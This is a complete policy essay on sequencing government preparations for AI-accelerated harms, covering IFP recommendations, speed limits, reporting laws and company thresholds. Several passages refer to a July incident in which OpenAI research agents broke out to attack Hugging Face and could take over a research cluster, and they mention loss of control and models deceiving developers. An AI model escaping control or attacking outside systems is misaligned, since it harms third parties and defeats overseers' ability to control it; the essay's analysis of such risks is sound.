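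This is worthwhile work, but it falls short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide problems.

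None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to study internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face breach as an example, but the agreed first phase covers only one training run.

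## How does the expected order change policy?

Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on what it reveals, and early enough. Some measures take weeks to work and others take years, so a government should not simply prepare for the domains in the order in which it expects them to cause harm. For each domain,

latest start = expected date of harm − time the measures need to work.

The figures in this table are invented.

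| Domain | Harm expected in | Measures need | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own systems | 1 year | 6 months | In 6 months |
| Cyberattack | 2 years | 18 months | In 6 months |
| Finance | 3 years | 1 year | In 2 years |
| Biology | 4 years | 5 years | A year ago |
| Robot workforce | 10 years | 4 years | In 6 years |

Biology is expected to be the fourth domain to suffer catastrophic harm, but preparations for it would need to start first because vaccine factories and disease surveillance take so long to build. Nobody knows precisely when harm would occur in each domain, so a cautious government would plan for early dates instead of average ones and start work sooner in every domain.

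### What each possible order recommends

If the first catastrophe starts inside an AI company, rules that apply only when a model goes on sale come too late. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack never went on sale. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require that outside evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally. They also suggest confining some tests to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside computers. An air gap would have kept the July agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped them from taking over OpenAI's research cluster unless it also separated them from that cluster.

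*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes 23 recommendations. One is to build a prototype computing cluster that could protect models from state-backed thieves and contain dangerous models during tests. The report cites an estimate of $37–50 million for a pilot and $277–345 million for a larger version, which is little compared with what companies spend on datacentres.

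If cyberattack comes first, defenders need the best models before attackers get them. The US government has run a 30-day early access programme, and Anthropic has a scheme for defenders called Project Glasswing, as does OpenAI with Daybreak. Thirty days may be enough to find many flaws and write fixes, but the water company in the earlier example needed up to a year to install a single fix. Early access will do little for such organisations unless they also get money and staff for maintenance.

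IFP proposes a three-year national effort to repair open-source software, with free computing power for those who defend critical infrastructure. It also proposes using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out a large class of memory errors. Its most useful suggestion may be to improve security at the cloud and IT companies that hold login details for thousands of customers. An attack through one such company could cause damage like NotPetya's, and protecting the company also protects customers who install no defenses themselves.

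How long access to closed models should stay restricted depends partly on how quickly other models catch up. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. The AI Security Institute put the lag in open models' hacking ability at four to seven months, so a defence plan based on eight could finish one to four months late. Restricting access also shuts out some defenders, as happened to some foreign banks with Mythos. An access list that favours large companies would miss small hospitals, though it could include the firms that supply their software.

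If finance is the first domain to suffer catastrophic harm and the cause is an attack, the advice is nearly the same, with clearing houses, payment systems and their suppliers near the top of the list for early access. If trading software causes the harm by accident, early access won't help. Regulators would need to limit how fast firms can put untested strategies into live markets, in addition to the trading halts they already have.

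If biology is the gravest danger, politicians can't wait for a cyber disaster to prompt them to act on DNA order screening and model safeguards. A supplier screens an order by comparing the DNA sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. A 2024 US government screening framework applied to researchers who received federal money. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement, and in August 2026 IFP was still asking the White House to provide it. IFP also wants Congress to pass a bill that would require suppliers to screen customers and orders.

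Mandatory screening matters because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. If nine of ten suppliers screen perfectly, a determined buyer can still use the tenth. Under a national law, buyers could still turn to suppliers abroad if those suppliers don't screen, but the law removes the easiest options. A buyer can also split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless piece, so suppliers would need some way to compare suspicious orders.

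Safeguards on models are urgent for a similar reason. A software maker can repair a flaw that a new model exposes, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that gives good advice on making a virus once it is released. Chan and colleagues warn that models capable of dangerous biology could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. Companies already reserve their least restricted biology models for approved researchers. A government that wanted to keep that restriction would have to decide whether to extend it to open-weight models.

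Other biological defences work regardless of who made the AI model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used AI at all. IFP recommends spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would add genetic sequencing to existing tests of travellers, wastewater and patients. It also recommends stockpiles of respirators, factories on standby to make medicines, and large trials of equipment that cleans indoor air. These measures would also reduce deaths from a natural pandemic, so they are easy to justify before anyone settles how much AI helps attackers.

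If physical production sets the pace, governments have years to write rules for automated factories. They have less time to govern chips, because controls on chipmaking equipment take years to affect the chip supply. These controls slow AI research as well as robotics, so they affect every domain, and their timing should not depend on when capable robots arrive. IFP supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend controls on deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print circuits onto chips, to all of China. Armed drones also need earlier attention because armies can make existing ones more dangerous with new software.

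### Acting at the source or in each domain

Restrictions on developing or using frontier models can reduce harm in every domain, including ones nobody has thought of, but they only affect companies the government can reach. Measures within a domain, such as patching or DNA screening, work against models made anywhere but protect only that domain.

Suppose four domains are equally dangerous, and models under a country's control account for 60 per cent of the risk in each. A rule at the source that halves the risk from those models lowers the total by 30 per cent. A patching programme that halves cyber risk from all models lowers the total by 12.5 per cent, because it does not affect the other three domains. If controlled models later account for only 20 per cent of the risk in each domain, the rule lowers the total by 10 per cent, which is less than the patching programme does.

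The approaches also complement each other. If restricting frontier models delays a threat by three months, defenders have three more months to install repairs. But if they don't use the time, the danger is the same when the delay ends. The case for restrictions is therefore strongest when there is something specific to finish during the delay, and a government can use the expected order of harms to decide what that should be.

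IFP builds this idea into its definition of "pacing", the word that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies used in a July 2026 letter to the US government. IFP would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to reassign chips and staff to serve customers, make AI safer or strengthen society's defences. IFP does not argue that companies should start pacing now.

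### Limits on progress, stopping experiments and emergency plans

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, a policy their summary calls a "speed limit on capabilities growth". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists other possible limits, including pauses at set capability levels and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement.

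An average of test scores would be a poor measure for a speed limit. If a law let a company's average score on ten tests rise by 5 points a quarter, a model that gained 50 points on the hacking test and nothing on the other nine would comply. GPT-6 Astra's sudden success on AISI's hardened network shows that such a jump is possible, so a useful law would need separate limits for hacking and biology.

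AI's hacking skill has recently been doubling every 4.7 months, so a separate limit that allowed it to double only once a year would cut its growth rate by about 60 per cent. A limit that strict might also restrict the coding ability that companies most want to improve, because hacking and debugging use much the same skills. And because a company can't know exactly how capable a model is until it has trained it, the limit would mostly govern whether the company could use the model for further research. That would still help, since the feedback loop depends on such use.

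The power to stop individual experiments seems more practical. Chan and colleagues want AI companies and datacentre operators to agree on procedures for incidents, including ways to pause particular research jobs. A government could then halt one training run without shutting down the whole datacentre. But this power wouldn't work without good information. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, but the on-call team advised against stopping it two weeks before the attack.

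This power could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow every company except its favourite. Written criteria, a time limit on each order and quick court review would reduce that danger but slow the response, which matters when agents can take over a network in five hours. A sensible compromise might be to let officials stop an experiment immediately for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

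The paper's scenarios for emergency planning include major cyber and biological incidents, loss of control over AI, mass unemployment and international conflict. It recommends war games and faster ways for institutions to respond, including careful use of AI in government. Governments would have to do this in advance because the paper projects that AI progress will become ten times as fast after about 17 months. A law that took two years to pass would come after the acceleration it was meant to control.

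The plans should differ by domain. A cyber plan needs a list of services that can run by hand and the order in which to restore the others. An outbreak plan needs stockpiles and a way to isolate patients before a vaccine exists. If an AI company loses control of its agents, officials need to know who can cut the power or network connection, and whether the people they would phone depend on the same compromised systems.

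### The 23 recommendations

IFP chose measures that it thinks would be worth having even if AI research never accelerates much. They fall into seven groups.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Reports of incidents involving internal models |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Risk management | 1 | Agreed thresholds for automated AI research |
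| Verification technology | 6 | A datacentre whose use outsiders can check |
| Resilience | 2 | Cybersecurity and biosecurity programmes |
| America's lead in AI | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

Of the 23 recommendations, seven concern America's lead and two concern resilience, one covering cyberattack and the other biology, though each of these two contains several projects. None is mainly about finance or robotics. This balance suits an order in which AI companies and cyberattack come first, but if biology is the gravest risk, its defences deserve a larger share than one recommendation in 23.

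Chan and colleagues favour mandatory reports on research automation, while IFP wants companies to publish most of the figures voluntarily. IFP would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. Mandatory reports seem better for the research figures, because the companies with the most alarming numbers have the strongest reasons to withhold them.

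### What existing rules cover

According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Comparing the main rules by domain shows other gaps.

| Rule | Does it reach internal use? | Domains it names |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Partly | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; loss of control; manipulation |
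| California's SB 53 | Yes | Weapons of the same four kinds; cyberattack and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Much the same as SB 53 |
| US rules on DNA synthesis | No | Biology |

EU regulation of internal use depends on whether a model ever reaches customers. Under the code, companies should assess risks throughout a model's development. But the Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely internally, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A research prototype like the one in the July breach might therefore escape the Act. The Act also excludes systems built exclusively for military use, including many armed drones.

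California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models in internal use. SB 53 also requires developers to regularly provide confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Neither law has requirements specific to automated AI research, and IFP judges that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Under SB 53, developers must report losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

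Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. This requirement would be unusual because it responds to AI speeding up AI research, before harm reaches any domain.

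Some approaches rely on companies' cooperation. One 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers that volunteered and given those developers some protection in lawsuits. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so nobody can enforce it against a company that ignores it.

No rule in the table lists market crashes that happen without an attacker, or accidents involving robots. Financial and product-safety regulators can deal with some of these harms under older laws, but they may lack information about the models involved. AI rules could require developers to share that information with them.

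### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. The table gives the versions from 2025.

| Company | One threshold | Another threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
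| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI progress dramatically accelerates, with about two years' worth at the 2018–2024 rate in one year |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | AI can fully automate any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost |

Whether faster progress crosses a company's threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. A result similar to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled would be close to Anthropic's acceleration threshold, far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, and arguably past Google DeepMind's, which gives no number. The comparison is loose because METR measured benchmark scores, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the computing power and efficiency behind its models.

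These thresholds mostly trigger better security and checks on the company's own models. They don't require a water company to make repairs or a DNA supplier to screen its orders. A company that crosses a threshold should also notify the government, so that agencies responsible for slower domains can begin their work. Outsiders also need to know why a company changes its thresholds, as Anthropic did with its definition of help with new biological weapons.

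### Lost benefits

The strongest objection to slowing AI research is that it also delays cures and other benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring some of these forward by years or decades, and they accept that delay does harm. If faster research would save 100,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean about 25,000 more deaths. A speed limit would have to prevent more harm than that to be worthwhile.

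The objection has little force against patching or disease surveillance, which don't slow research. It has some force against biology safeguards because they block legitimate scientists as well as attackers, though giving approved researchers access reduces this problem. IFP argues that moving chips from AI research to customers could even spread existing benefits faster. It might, but the customers would be using older models, and some cures may need newer ones.

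Doing nothing could also mean losing benefits if a disaster then led to crude laws. IFP reports that fourteen states were considering moratoriums on datacentres and that New York had paused permits for the largest. A ban on datacentres would restrict medical AI as much as dangerous research, and would do little about models that already exist.

### Foreign competition

A country that slows its own companies may let others catch up. IFP puts America's lead over China at about eight months, so a three-month pause that China didn't match would leave about five. This is a serious problem for long pauses in frontier research, but not for many biological and cyber defences, which would protect Americans from Chinese models too.

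IFP wants to lengthen the American lead first. It estimates that American companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that tighter chip controls could raise this to well over a hundred times and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones could add about seven months, according to an American industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead might exceed two years in the best case. That looks optimistic, because the current lead of eight months plus those seven would still leave chip controls to add at least nine. Chan and colleagues point out that a longer lead is also dangerous, because rivals who expect to fall decisively behind might threaten or take pre-emptive action.

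Agreements would allow both sides to slow down, but only if each could check the other. In *Import AI 468*, Clark summarises a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms compete, and each firm's advances raise the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both their future profits. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

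In this model, more transparency can make an early stop less likely, because a firm that can quickly see whether the other has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. Even faster detection makes stopping stable again. The firms in the model know the risk of disaster, whereas real companies disagree about it, but the result is still a good reason to combine disclosure with a prior agreement about who stops and when.

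The technology for checking such an agreement is immature. Engineers could infer what a datacentre is doing from its power use, or rerun small samples of its work to see whether the results match the owner's account. IFP reports that, by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on these methods. Without such methods, governments would need intrusive inspections or the shutdown of whole datacentres. IFP therefore wants six measures to develop the technology before anyone needs it.

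### Openly released models

Open-weight models weaken every rule that depends on the developer keeping control of the model. A speed limit on American companies won't affect a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

Developers can test an open model more thoroughly before releasing it. Clark describes how the company Thinking Machines tested its model Inkling. Four outside organisations examined the model, and the company trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker might. These versions gave no new uplift on cyber tasks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and they performed about as well as existing open models.

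This is the right kind of test, since it measures what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. But it compares the model with existing open models, so the standard loosens as those models improve. If each release is 10 per cent more capable than the last and every developer considers that acceptable, ten releases make open models about 2.6 times as capable. A fixed limit would avoid this, at least for biology, where nobody can repair the damage afterwards. Thinking Machines is also considering releasing future models in stages, first through its own service and later as a download. That would let it discover some misuse while it could still withdraw the model.

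### Weak evidence of acceleration

Governments have to decide whether to act without knowing whether AI research will accelerate much further. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) notes that the 22 authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Several work at AI companies, but they wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. IFP wrote in August that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests did. METR's later finding supports Anthropic's result, but only for one company.

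Weak evidence is a good argument against an immediate speed limit, which would delay useful research for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small. But ransomware and natural pandemics already justify faster patching and better disease surveillance, whatever the risk from AI-accelerated research. Mandatory reporting is also worthwhile while the evidence is weak, because it would impose little burden and provide the evidence that sceptics ask for.

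Governments can prepare disruptive measures, such as a pause, now without using them. Officials could choose the indicator and threshold for a pause, test the procedure in an exercise and write down what would end it. A threshold based on harm would be crossed too late in biology, where the dangerous knowledge might already be public. One based on research speed would give earlier warning but more false alarms. To limit the disruption from false alarms, officials could respond first with monthly tests and extra work on the slowest defences, and pause only if the tests confirmed a dangerous new ability.
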